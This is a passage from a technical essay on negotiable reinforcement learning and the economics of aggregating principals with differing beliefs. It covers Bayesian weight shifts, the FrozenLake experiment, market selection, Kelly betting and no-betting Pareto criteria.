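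w₁L₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h, α] + w₂L₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h, α].

Critch draws two instructions from this theorem. The agent must use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal, and it must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent has observed. The ratio of the two current weights is therefore the original ratio w₁/w₂ multiplied by L₁(h)/L₂(h).

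The papers state the rule as both necessary and sufficient, for every history. Strictly, it is necessary only after histories that the policy can produce. A policy that would act foolishly after a step it never takes can still be optimal in advance, because the foolish action does not affect anyone's expected utility.

#### Looking before dividing

Working backwards matters when an early action affects what the agent will observe. Suppose the cake is in a dark room, and the robot must first decide whether to switch on the light. If it does, the best score at the next step is 13.5 after red and 13.5 after green, for a total of 27. If it leaves the light off, it learns nothing, the weights stay at one half each, and its best option is to split the cake for a score of 20. The robot therefore switches on the light. Neither Alice nor Bob would have any use for the light as the robot's sole owner,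 but when they share the robot, the light is worth 7 units of utility to each of them.

### Choosing the starting weights

The theorem does not determine the starting weights. In the cake example, every Pareto-optimal policy that involves no randomisation appears in this table:

| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
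| 1/19 to 2/11 | split | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | all to Alice | split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The bet is the right policy for a wide range of weights, so Alice and Bob could disagree about who deserves priority and still want the same robot. The table does not include the policy of always splitting the cake. The last row is Pareto-optimal but ignores Bob. Critch points out that two nations would be unlikely to agree to such a policy, so Pareto optimality alone cannot settle the negotiation.

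He also notes that a principal who has an alternative to the shared agent will refuse any deal worth less than that alternative. Suppose Alice could get 28.5 without Bob. She would refuse the bet, which gives her 27, but the policy in the next row gives her 29. Using the bet with probability 1/4 and that policy with probability 3/4 gives her exactly 28.5 and leaves Bob with 20.25. The robot then gives Alice the cake if it is red. If it is green, the robot splits it with probability 3/4 and gives it all to Bob with probability 1/4.

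This mixture satisfies the theorem if Alice's weight is exactly 9/11. But at that weight, splitting a green cake and giving it to Bob have the same score, so the theorem permits any odds between the two options. Alice and Bob would have to write the odds into their agreement. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly, so that the boundary of the attainable set is curved and each point on it has its own weights.

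#### When a weight is zero

The three papers use two definitions of Pareto optimality. Critch, and later Desai and colleagues, require only weak optimality, meaning that no other policy is better for both principals. Critch and Russell use the stricter definition. Since a zero weight guarantees only weak optimality, the theorem as stated is correct only for the weaker definition.

To see the difference, suppose Alice is certain that the cake is red, and give her a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0. If the cake turns out to be green, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0 and Bob's is already 0, so every action scores 0 and the rule allows the robot to give Alice a green cake too. No policy gives Alice an expected utility above 30, so giving her the cake whatever its color is Pareto-optimal in the weaker sense. But giving a green cake to Bob would raise his expected utility from 0 to 27 without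 lowering Alice's, since she is certain the cake is not green.

The theorem holds for the stricter definition if we require both weights to be positive. This requirement excludes no fully Pareto-optimal policy, because there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, so the attainable set has straight sides.

### Harsanyi's formula as a special case

If the principals have the same beliefs, L₁(h) and L₂(h) are equal after every history. We can remove this common factor, and the two expectations become one. The agent then maximises

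E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ | h, α]

with the weights it started with, which is Harsanyi's formula.

The weights can also stay fixed when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob might agree on the odds of every observation but disagree about something the agent will never observe, such as what happens after its last action. Their weights would never shift, but the agent would still need to estimate each person's expected utility using that person's own beliefs.

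Critch and Russell describe Harsanyi's theorem as the claim that, with a common prior, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities. That claim is the geometric fact about choosing one option from a set, whereas Harsanyi's 1955 theorem concerns society's whole ranking. The papers on negotiable reinforcement learning describe the optimal policies in a given set without assuming that the agent has preferences.

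Their result therefore extends the formula by keeping the weighted sum of ex ante expected utilities but calculating each from that principal's own prior. In general, the same choices can't be reproduced by combining a single probability assignment with one weighted utility function, so the single belief is lost. Mongin's impossibility proof starts from the same weighted sum and diverges from the theorem only when it requires society to have a single belief.

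### One agent with state-dependent utility

We can still describe the agent as a single expected-utility maximiser by treating the result of the imaginary coin toss as part of the state of the world. The agent then has one set of beliefs about everything, including the coin, and a utility function that depends on how the coin landed.

We can also leave the coin out and let utility depend on the colour of the cake. With starting weights of one half, the agent's probability of red is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. Its utility function is then

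0.9U(Alice) + 0.1U(Bob) if the cake is red, and

0.1U(Alice) + 0.9U(Bob) if it is green.

An agent with these beliefs and utilities would choose the same policy as before. In general, the agent assigns a state s the probability w₁P₁(s) + w₂P₂(s), and each principal's share of the utility in that state is the probability, given s, that the coin landed on that principal's side.

This description is not unique, because the robot's utility can vary freely with the state. The robot would make the same choices if it assigned red a probability of 0.25 and its utility were twice as large after red and two thirds as large after green.

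#### Economists' view of the same formula

Economists knew the formula before Critch. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts and State-Dependent Utility Theory* (1998), Mongin re-examined his impossibility theorem, this time letting utility depend on the state. With no further restriction on utility, he proved that society satisfies Pareto indifference exactly when its utility in each state is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities in that state, up to a constant, with the same weights in every state. Each individual's utility here already includes that person's probability of the state. In the cake example, this is the sum that the robot maximises.

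Mongin nevertheless called this a mathematically trivial solution. He was thinking of an insurer who consults several experts before deciding which policy to sell. The insurer is a person who wants to form a view, so it is natural to hold her to the same standards of rationality as the experts. If her choices reveal no definite probabilities, she has not formed a view about the risks.

The objection has less force against a robot that Alice and Bob have commissioned. They want it to carry out an agreement, which they can judge by their own beliefs whether or not the robot has any, so the drawback Mongin saw in the formula does not harm them. It would matter to a third party who wanted to consult the robot about the colour of the next cake, because the robot's choices would not imply a single answer.

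More demanding theories of state-dependent utility do not generally justify giving the agent a single belief. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) considers two expected-utility maximisers whose utility may depend on the state but can still be identified. It finds that a compromise between them can respect their shared preferences and itself maximise expected utility only under very restrictive conditions. Negotiable reinforcement learning avoids these conditions because it does not require the agent's probabilities to be identifiable.

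Decision analysts have a similar formula. According to *Foundations for Group Decision Analysis*, each member of a group should first analyse the options alone, using the events and consequences that member considers relevant. If the members and the group accept certain assumptions about rational choice, the group should then rank the options by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. The members may frame the decision quite differently, just as two principals may use POMDPs with different states, but the group must still specify the weights. Critch extends the formula to a sequence of observations and actions, over which the initial weights shift.

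#### What the coin stands for

Desai and colleagues describe the agent's probability for each side of the coin as its belief about which principal's utility function is "correct". The agent then appears to learn about values as well as facts from each observation. If the cake is red, the agent becomes more confident both that the world is as Alice thinks and that Alice's utility function is the one to pursue.

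Critch finds this reading somewhat unnatural. The coin is an invention that links two separate matters, how the world works and what the agent ought to do. Alice and Bob make no such link. Seeing a red cake gives Bob no reason to care less about having cake, and he keeps the same utility function throughout. Critch speculates that a person whose mind worked like the combined agent might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question. The proof uses the coin only to write a weighted sum as a single expectation, so it does not depend on any of these interpretations.

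### Planning, not learning

One reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) objected that the agent knows both principals' models from the start and calculates its actions from them, according to the reviews that the machine-learning conference NIPS published alongside the paper. The name "negotiable reinforcement learning" suggests an agent that learns from rewards by trial and error, but the reviewer would classify the work as sequential decision-making under uncertainty and was not persuaded by the authors' reply.

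The objection is fair as far as the theorem goes. The agent updates the odds of the imaginary coin, but only between two models it already has, and it never has to discover a principal's beliefs or utilities. Desai and colleagues do connect their construction to a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent is uncertain which model of the world is true, but their experiment uses a standard POMDP planning method. Any such method will do, because step 2 of the proof turns the problem of serving two principals into an ordinary single-agent problem. Critch lists learning the principals' priors and utility functions as future work, along with giving the principals a reason to report both honestly.

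Another reviewer doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The cake example partly answers this objection, because the bet gives Alice and Bob the same expected utility, and each expects more from it than from an equal split. A Pareto-optimal policy can therefore be fair before the outcome is known. But the bet always leaves one of them with no cake. If Alice and Bob care about ending up with equal shares, their utility functions should include this, and the utilities 0, 20 and 30 would no longer be correct.

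## How shifting priorities play out over time

When a robot divides a single cake, its owners' weights shift only once. Over a longer task, each new observation multiplies the weights again, so the effect of a modest difference between two owners' predictions can compound until one of them has nearly all the influence.

### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues observed this process in a simulation based on FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time. Their version has two goals. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2, in which case the agent slides onto a different neighbouring square.

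The agent's best move depends on its position and on the current odds of the imaginary coin that represents the principals' weights. These odds can take infinitely many values, so the researchers used point-based value iteration, which works out good plans for a finite sample of beliefs (331 here) and uses them for the beliefs in between.

In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set out towards goal 2, in the top right-hand corner. By frame 9 it had made eight moves, and it then turned towards goal 1. Principal 1 had given each success a probability of 1 and principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied principal 1's weight relative to principal 2's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. Eight successes multiplied it by 1.25⁸, or about 6. If the weights had started equal, principal 1 would have had 86 per cent of the total when the agent turned.

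In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Principal 1 had given failure a probability of zero, so principal 1's weight fell to zero permanently and the agent went to goal 2. If principal 1 had given failure a probability of 1 per cent, the failed move would have divided principal 1's relative weight by 20, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it.

A principal who expects little more from the agent may want to end the agreement. Desai and colleagues therefore estimated what the losing principal would expect at each point of the two runs. They simulated 100 continuations from every position, in the world as that principal believed it to be, and averaged the rewards. In the second run, principal 1 expected nothing more after the first slip. In the first run, principal 2 thought the agent had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until frame 9, when the estimate fell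 sharply. Principal 2 expected one move in five to fail, and a single failure would have given principal 2 all the weight. Under principal 2's beliefs, the eight successes were bad luck, with a probability of 0.8⁸, or about one in six.

The experiment illustrates the theorem in one small environment. The agent always knew its position and was uncertain only about which principal's account of the moves was right. The theorem also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, but the researchers did not test such a case. They also did not compare their agent with one whose weights stay fixed.

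### Why the better predictor gains weight

Suppose Alice and Bob's robot divides a new cake every day. Alice thinks each cake is red with probability 0.9, Bob thinks it is red with probability 0.1, and neither changes this view as more cakes arrive. Each red cake multiplies Alice's relative weight by 9, and each green cake divides it by 9. After seven red cakes and three green ones, her relative weight is 9⁷/9³ = 9⁴ = 6,561 times its starting value.

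Neither prior matches a frequency of 70 per cent, but Alice's gave the observed colours a much higher probability than Bob's did:

| Probability of red | Probability of the ten colours, in the order seen | Distance from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (Alice) | 0.00048 | 0.154 |
| 0.1 (Bob) | 0.00000007 | 1.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.00222 | 0 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how badly a probability p predicts events whose true frequency is q:

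D(p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

This distance decides who gains because it determines how the logarithm of Alice's relative weight changes. A red cake adds ln(0.9/0.1) to the logarithm and a green cake adds ln(0.1/0.9). If a fraction q of the cakes are red, the average change per cake is D(Bob) − D(Alice), which here is 1.033 − 0.154 = 0.879. By the law of large numbers, the observed fraction of red cakes settles near the true probability, so in the long run the logarithm grows by about 0.879 per cake on average. The relative weight therefore grows without limit, by a factor of about 2.4 per cake.

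A principal whose prior is closer to the truth in percentage points can still lose weight to one whose prior is further away. If the true frequency of red is 90 per cent, a principal who says 99 per cent is off by 9 points and one who says 80 per cent is off by 10, but their distances from the truth are 0.144 and 0.037. The first principal's distance is larger because they lose a great deal of weight whenever a green cake appears. Principal 1 on the frozen lake was an extreme case, since a prior that rules out something that happens is infinitely far from the truth.

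A principal who learns can overtake both Alice and Bob. Suppose Cleo also owns a share of the robot and initially regards every frequency of red as equally likely. She revises her prediction after each cake. Her prior gives the ten colours seen so far a probability of 1/1,320, or about 0.00076, so her weight has grown about 1.6 times as much as Alice's. After 70 red cakes and 30 green ones, it would have grown more than 500,000 times as much.

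#### What the shifts do to the cakes

In the case with only Alice and Bob, they start with equal weights, and their utilities add up from day to day. After seeing a cake, the robot gives Alice all of it if her weight is at least twice Bob's. This happens whenever red cakes have outnumbered green ones so far, counting the present cake. If the numbers are equal, the robot splits the cake, and if green is ahead, Bob gets it all. After seven red cakes and three green ones, a green cake on the eleventh day goes to Alice.

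Bob could ask for a separate bet on each cake, so that he would always get the green ones. At the outset, both would expect less from this than from the optimal policy. For the second day, each expects 27 from separate bets. Under the optimal policy, Alice gets a whole cake if both cakes have been red and half a cake if there has been one of each colour, so she expects 0.81 × 30 + 0.18 × 20 = 27.9. Bob expects the same by his own beliefs. Each also expects to get nearly every cake under the optimal policy as the days go by.

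### Sharing wealth by the same formula

Economists derived a similar rule for people who share a risky income. Suppose a planner divides a total wealth e(s) in each state s among people who all have logarithmic utility. Person i has weight wᵢ, gives state s the probability pᵢ(s), and receives cᵢ(s). The planner maximises the sum, over all people and states, of

wᵢ pᵢ(s) ln cᵢ(s).

At the best division, the planner cannot raise this sum by moving a little wealth from one person to another within a state. The gain from giving person i slightly more is wᵢpᵢ(s)/cᵢ(s) per unit of wealth, so this ratio must be the same for everybody in that state. Each person's wealth is therefore proportional to wᵢpᵢ(s), and since the amounts must add up to e(s),

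cᵢ(s)/e(s) = wᵢpᵢ(s) / [w₁p₁(s) + … + wₙpₙ(s)].

This is Bayes' rule, with the weights in place of prior probabilities. The same formula gives the robot's updated odds on the imaginary coin. If Alice and Bob have equal weights and share wealth instead of cake, Alice gets 90 per cent of the wealth when red comes up.

With other utility functions, the weights shift in the same way but do not translate directly into shares. For people who discount the future, the general condition is that, in each state and period, the product of weight, discount factor, probability and marginal utility must be the same for everyone (Blume and Easley 2008, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*).

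#### Syndicates

The formula also answers a question about what the group believes. If we substitute the optimal shares into the planner's sum, what remains, apart from a constant, is the sum over states of

[w₁p₁(s) + … + wₙpₙ(s)] ln e(s).

When choosing between ventures that affect only total wealth, the planner therefore acts like one person with logarithmic utility and the weighted average of everyone's beliefs. This is consistent with Mongin's impossibility theorems, which concern a society that ranks every act, including acts that fix who gets what. The planner here ranks only totals and can divide each one as it likes.

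Robert Wilson found results of this kind half a century before the papers on negotiable reinforcement learning. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), he worked out how a syndicate, a group that shares the proceeds of a joint venture, should pay itself dividends over time. In the special case he solved, the group acts like an individual whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members. He treated the problem more generally in his theory of syndicates, published in 1968.

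In that theory, it matters a great deal whether the members' contracts are linear, meaning that each person's payment rises in a straight line with the total. Contracts under logarithmic utility are linear because each person gets a fixed percentage of the total in each state. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result by showing that, when beliefs differ, linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary for a group to act as a syndicate.

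### Who survives in a market

Under standard conditions, people who can trade claims on every state at every date (complete markets) reach a Pareto-optimal outcome without a planner. That outcome satisfies the planner's condition for some set of weights. In Blume and Easley's simplest example, traders have logarithmic utility, equal patience and fixed beliefs about a repeated event. The price of a claim that pays 1 if the event occurs is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth, and each trader's share of wealth changes by Bayes' rule.

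The long-run result does not depend on logarithmic utility. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) studied one kind of economy and showed that if all traders are equally patient and some predict correctly, only those who predict correctly keep a lasting share. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto-optimal allocation in an economy whose total wealth stays within fixed bounds. In such an economy, whether a consumer survives depends only on beliefs and discount factors, not on attitudes to risk.

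For fixed beliefs about independent events, a trader vanishes if another has a higher value of

ln(discount factor) − (Kullback–Leibler distance from the truth).

Patience can therefore make up for error. If the true frequency of red is 70 per cent, a trader with Alice's beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95 scores −0.051 − 0.154 = −0.205. A trader with perfectly accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.8 scores −0.223 and eventually loses everything to the first. The 2006 paper gave a more general condition for vanishing when traders learn and differ in patience, but Massari (2013) refuted it with a counterexample in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*.

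Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain why traders willingly accept the risk of ruin. A trader who is certain that 90 per cent of draws will be red assigns probability zero to the set of infinite sequences with any other long-run frequency. She would give up everything she owns in those sequences for a little more in the ones she thinks possible. A trader who is certain that the figure is 10 per cent will gladly make the opposite exchange. For the same reason, both Alice and Bob expect to get almost every cake.

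Incomplete markets can fail to favor traders with accurate beliefs. Over-optimistic traders may push the price of an asset so high that accurate traders prefer to spend now and save little, and the accurate traders' share of wealth may then shrink toward zero. Negotiable reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the policy depend on every observation, much as complete markets let traders buy claims on every state.

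#### What selection throws away

The winner of this process is only the best predictor in the group. If Alice and Bob are the only traders and 70 per cent of draws are red, the market's probability of red ends up at Alice's belief of 0.9. It started at 0.5, when they had equal wealth, and the table shows that this was closer to the truth than either trader's belief. If Alice had held three quarters of the wealth, the market's probability would have been exactly 0.7. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticises the standard models on this point, arguing that when the market selects the most accurate agent, it loses the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite biases.

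A shared robot has the same weakness. Once nearly all the weight has gone to Alice, the robot acts on her estimate of 0.9, even though 0.7 would fit its own record of cakes better. The policy is optimal by the standard Alice and Bob chose, because each judged it by a prior that ruled out a frequency of 0.7.

### Kelly bettors

The Kelly rule for betting, which John Kelly published in 1956, leads to the same arithmetic. A gambler who follows it stakes the fraction of her money that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, so that her wealth grows as fast as possible over a long series of bets. If a claim that pays 1 when an event occurs costs m, and she gives the event a higher probability p, she should stake the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m).

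Suppose Alice and Bob have $50 each and the price of a claim on red is 0.5. Alice stakes (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5, or 80 per cent, of her money on red, and Bob stakes 80 per cent of his on green. If red comes up, Alice has $90 and Bob $10.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that this holds for any number of Kelly bettors. The price that balances their bets is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities. After each bet, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave the actual outcome divided by the market's probability for it.

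The market's probability for a whole sequence of events is the average of the bettors' probabilities for that sequence, weighted by their initial wealth. It is therefore never lower than the best bettor's probability multiplied by that bettor's initial share of the wealth. In the ten-cake example, a market of Alice and Bob would have given the sequence of colours at least half the probability that Alice gave it.

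Market prices can also adjust to evidence when no bettor changes their beliefs, provided those beliefs vary enough. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 bettors started with equal wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs. After an event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who gave it a probability of about two thirds. Over 150 rounds, the market price stayed very close to the event's observed frequency.

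Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to moving one's belief towards the market price and then following the full rule. If Alice and Bob both stake half as much, Alice has $70 after a red result instead of $90. In the simulation, wealth stayed more evenly spread among bettors who staked a fifth of the full amount, but the price remained volatile and depended more on recent results. If principals' weights moved this slowly, the agent's later decisions would generally no longer be Pareto-optimal by the principals' original priors.

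### Which parts of the theorem were new

Critch and Russell present the objective in their theorem as novel. They, and Critch in a separate paper, compare it with work on voting, bargaining and planning with several objectives, and argue that none of the planning research they survey deals with principals whose beliefs differ. Their surveys omit the economics of risk-sharing, where several parts of the theorem were already familiar. Economists knew about the weighted sum and knew that influence moves towards the better predictor, and Wilson had solved a sequential case in 1967.

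The papers on negotiable reinforcement learning extend these ideas to a more general decision problem. In the market models above, people divide wealth, and their decisions don't affect which state occurs. In a POMDP, the agent may have only a few indivisible actions. Those actions can change both the world and what the agent sees, and a principal's utility may depend on the entire course of events.

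### Whose interest the bets serve

Critch describes the shifts as bets that both principals are happy to make. In the post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, Abram Demski disputes part of this description. Demski imagines a coalition whose members negotiate a Pareto-optimal policy, and observes that they in effect stake their weights by the Kelly rule. For a selfish person, the main justification for that rule is a utility that rises with the logarithm of what she stakes, but the members' utilities rarely depend on their weights in this way.

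The cake example shows why. Once the robot has seen the cake, what Alice gets changes only when her share of the total weight crosses 1/3 or 2/3. If she cared only about this cake, she would be indifferent to a bet that could move her share from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6, but she would care a great deal about one that could take it below 1/3. The formula for shifting the weights does not depend on these thresholds.

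Demski concludes that the members bet for the good of the group, since exchanging weight in this way keeps the whole policy Pareto-optimal. Any one member may still do worse than under fixed weights. Suppose Alice's starting weight is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.3. A robot that keeps these weights after seeing the cake always gives it to Alice, who gets 30 while Bob gets 0. If the weights shift, who gets the cake depends on its colour, and each expects 27. Alice expects 3 less than under fixed weights, so she has no selfish reason to let her weight change. With equal starting weights, both expect more if the weights shift, so both have a selfish reason to prefer shifting weights.

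Demski calls these bets "altruistic", but principals who are still negotiating don't need to be altruistic. They accept or refuse a policy as a whole, and self-interest is enough reason to accept one that beats their alternatives. They also negotiate the starting weight, and a weight of 0.7 is worth less to Alice if it will shift than if it will stay fixed.

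## Keeping one rational society by limiting which agreements count

Negotiable reinforcement learning lets the principals act on any agreement they reach, including a bet, but the resulting agent has no single belief. Several economists instead keep a society with one belief and one utility function, and allow it to overrule its members when their agreement depends on contradictory beliefs.

### Why some agreements may not count

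*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades. In the first, Ann and Bob each have an apple and a banana. An apple is worth two bananas to Ann, and a banana is worth two apples to Bob, so she gives him her banana for his apple. In the second, each has a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bob thinks the chance is one third, and they bet their dollars on it.

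The same equations describe trading fruit and betting on the price of oil. In the bet, dollars if oil is expensive and dollars if it is cheap take the place of apples and bananas. But the bet depends on a disagreement about oil in which Ann and Bob cannot both be right, whereas Ann cannot be mistaken about preferring apples. No single probability would lead both of them to expect a gain from the bet.

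Some bets also destroy something. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) retells a story in which the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson disagreed about the filling of a pillow. Stiglitz was 90 per cent sure that it was natural, and Wilson was 90 per cent sure that it was not. Each staked $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 for a new one. Each man expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35 and expected the other to lose $85. Together they would be $50 worse off, whatever was in the pillow.

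A society that refuses to endorse such bets needs probabilities of its own. People can trade fruit without anyone else's approval, but a country has to decide as a whole whether to build nuclear power stations or go to war. Gilboa and colleagues also argued in their 2004 paper that if nobody could combine the beliefs and tastes of a whole population, a governing party might feel excused from representing anyone but its own supporters.

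This position depends on a real difference between beliefs and tastes. Savage derived both from preferences, and some theorists hold that a probability is only part of a mathematical description of someone's choices. On that view, the bet on oil is no more mistaken than the exchange of fruit. The 2014 paper accepts that this view is coherent but finds it unhelpful in practice. Someone planning to retire to Greenland might ask an expert how warm it will be in twenty years, but not what to enjoy.

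Even so, an observer may be unable to tell from people's choices whether their agreement is spurious, because choices no longer determine beliefs once utility may depend on the state (Dietrich 2021, *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*). Some conclude that we should be more wary of Pareto conditions, and others that we should drop the idea of spurious unanimity and respect every agreement.

### Agreement about the probabilities

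The 2004 paper limits Pareto indifference to acts whose risks everyone agrees on. Gilboa and colleagues call an act a lottery if all individuals assign the same probabilities to its possible outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. The condition doesn't apply to other acts, so society may reject the duel that both men want to fight.

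They prove that, in Savage's framework, society satisfies this condition exactly when both of the following hold for every event E and outcome x:

p₀(E) = v₁p₁(E) + … + vₙpₙ(E), and

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

Here p₀ and u₀ are society's probabilities and utilities, and the belief weights v₁, …, vₙ add up to one. A person's belief weight can differ from her utility weight. For example, society could rely heavily on a meteorologist's view of the weather without giving her interests more weight than anyone else's.

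The condition mentions only events whose probabilities everyone agrees on, but it restricts society's beliefs about all the others. The proof explains how.

**Step 1.** Suppose every individual gives event E a probability of one half, and society prefers outcome x to outcome y. One act yields x if E occurs and y otherwise, and another yields y if E occurs and x otherwise. Both are lotteries, and every individual is indifferent between them, so society is too. Society's probability of E must therefore also be one half.

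**Step 2.** Each event has a list of probabilities, society's followed by each individual's. Savage's framework lets us divide events as finely as we like, so these lists form a convex set by a theorem of Aleksei Lyapunov. Suppose every individual thinks events F and G are equally likely, but society thinks F is more likely. The midpoint between the lists for F and "not G" is then one half for every individual and more than one half for society. Because the set is convex, some event has this midpoint as its list, which contradicts step 1. Society's probability of an event therefore depends only on the individuals' probabilities of it.

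**Step 3.** The set is convex, so any mixture of two events' lists is the list of some third event. Society's probability for the third event must therefore be the same mixture of its probabilities for the first two. Society also gives an impossible event probability zero, so its probability for any event must be a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities. The weights add up to one because society and every individual give the certain event probability one.

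**Step 4.** Lyapunov's theorem also implies that, for any odds, there are events to which everyone assigns those odds. The individuals and society can therefore rank lotteries of the kind Harsanyi studied, and his theorem gives the utility weights.

#### Negative weights and private affairs

The belief weights may be negative. If Ann's probability of rain is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.3, weights of 2 and −1 give society a probability of 0.9, higher than either. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, derive a remedy from a result of Mongin's. They consider acts with only two possible outcomes, one of which everyone, including society, prefers. If every individual ranks one such act at least as high as another, society must too. In effect, society must think one event at least as likely as another if all its members do. Its belief is then an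 average with no negative weights, so its probability of rain lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

Averaging can lead society to overrule people about their own affairs. Suppose society's averaged probability of rain is 0.45, and there is a prize that only Ann cares about. Ann thinks rain is more likely than not, so she would rather receive the prize if it rains. Society would rather she received it if it is dry. Unlike the duel, this case does not involve spurious unanimity. Society's only ground for overruling Ann is that it trusts its own estimate more than hers.

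### Trades that a shared belief could justify

The restricted condition also fails to support some useful trades. In an example from the 2014 paper, Agnes, a computer scientist, has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but does not want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30 per cent, but he is indifferent to risk and offers the $1 million for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million.

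Agnes and Barry disagree about the odds, so the restricted condition does not apply. But their disagreement is not what makes the deal attractive. If Barry were as confident as Agnes, he would expect to gain even more. To distinguish this deal from a bet, Gilboa and colleagues set two requirements for preferring a new arrangement to an old one:

- everyone affected prefers the new arrangement by their own beliefs;
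- there is some probability assignment under which everyone affected would prefer it.

A person is affected if she prefers one arrangement to the other in at least one state. Nobody needs to hold the belief in the second requirement. For Agnes and Barry, the belief that success has a 90 per cent chance meets that requirement.

Two cases illustrate the test. In both, Ann and Bob each have utility equal to the square root of their money. In the first, Ann has 100 if it rains and nothing if it is dry, and Bob has the reverse. Ann's probability of rain is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.3. They can pool their holdings so that each has 50 for certain. In the second, each already has 50 for certain, and they consider betting all of it on the weather. Ann's probability of rain is now 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2.

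| Change | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Shared probabilities of rain at which both gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool opposite holdings | rises from 6 to 7.07 | rises from 7 to 7.07 | between 0.293 and 0.707 |
| Bet a certain 50 | rises from 7.07 to 8 | rises from 7.07 to 8 | none |

The pooling arrangement passes, but the bet fails because Ann gains from it only if the probability of rain is above 0.707, and Bob gains only if it is below 0.293.

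No bet of this kind can pass. A person who does not enjoy risk will give up a guaranteed sum only if she expects to have more on average. The bet leaves the total amount of money unchanged, so the parties cannot all expect more under a shared belief.

#### Checking a trade without knowing the beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues also express the second requirement in terms of weighted sums of utility. Some shared belief favours the change for everyone affected if and only if, for every set of non-negative weights adding up to one, the change raises the weighted sum in at least one state.

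With equal weights, the bet gives (10 + 0)/2 = 5 in either weather, compared with 7.07 for keeping the money, so no shared belief can justify the bet. Pooling gives 7.07 in both states, whatever the weights. If Ann's weight is w, the original holdings give 10w in the rain and 10(1 − w) in dry weather. At least one of these is no more than 5, so pooling is better in that state.

This check uses only the parties' utilities, so a regulator could apply it to pension funds by specifying which utility functions they may use, without knowing what each fund manager believes.

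The 2014 paper also proves that a bookmaker who saw a trade that everyone wants but that fails this check could profit from it if the parties were later fully insured against risk. The bookmaker could design a bet that some of them would accept, and take a fee. Choosing the form of the bet wouldn't require knowing their exact probabilities, though the size of the stakes might depend on them.

#### Limits of the test

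The test does not require society to prevent the bet on the weather. Ann and Bob both prefer the bet, so keeping their money fails the first requirement. Under the test, neither option is better than the other.

A society with a single belief also cannot follow every preference that passes. Ann's wish to receive her private prize in the rain passes when her own belief is used as the shared one, and so does Bob's wish to receive his in dry weather. As before, no single probability of rain fits both wishes if the value society places on each prize doesn't depend on the weather. The 2014 paper avoids this contradiction by not requiring society to have a complete ranking, so its result lacks part of what the 2004 theorem secured.

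Allowing any hypothetical belief can also let a bet through. In another example from the paper, Abigail and Bart have 2 units of money each in every state and care only about expected money. An investment would replace these with the following amounts:

| State | Abigail | Bart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. If all three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3, which is more than 2, so the investment passes. But neither thinks state 3 is possible, so by their actual beliefs they are betting against each other and wasting a quarter of their money.

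Gilboa and colleagues consider limiting the test to mixtures of the parties' actual beliefs, which would exclude this investment. They decide against it because when the parties disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and all of them may be. In the later paper *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may be too narrow for people who do not assign a single probability to each event.

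### Requiring every belief in the group to give the same answer

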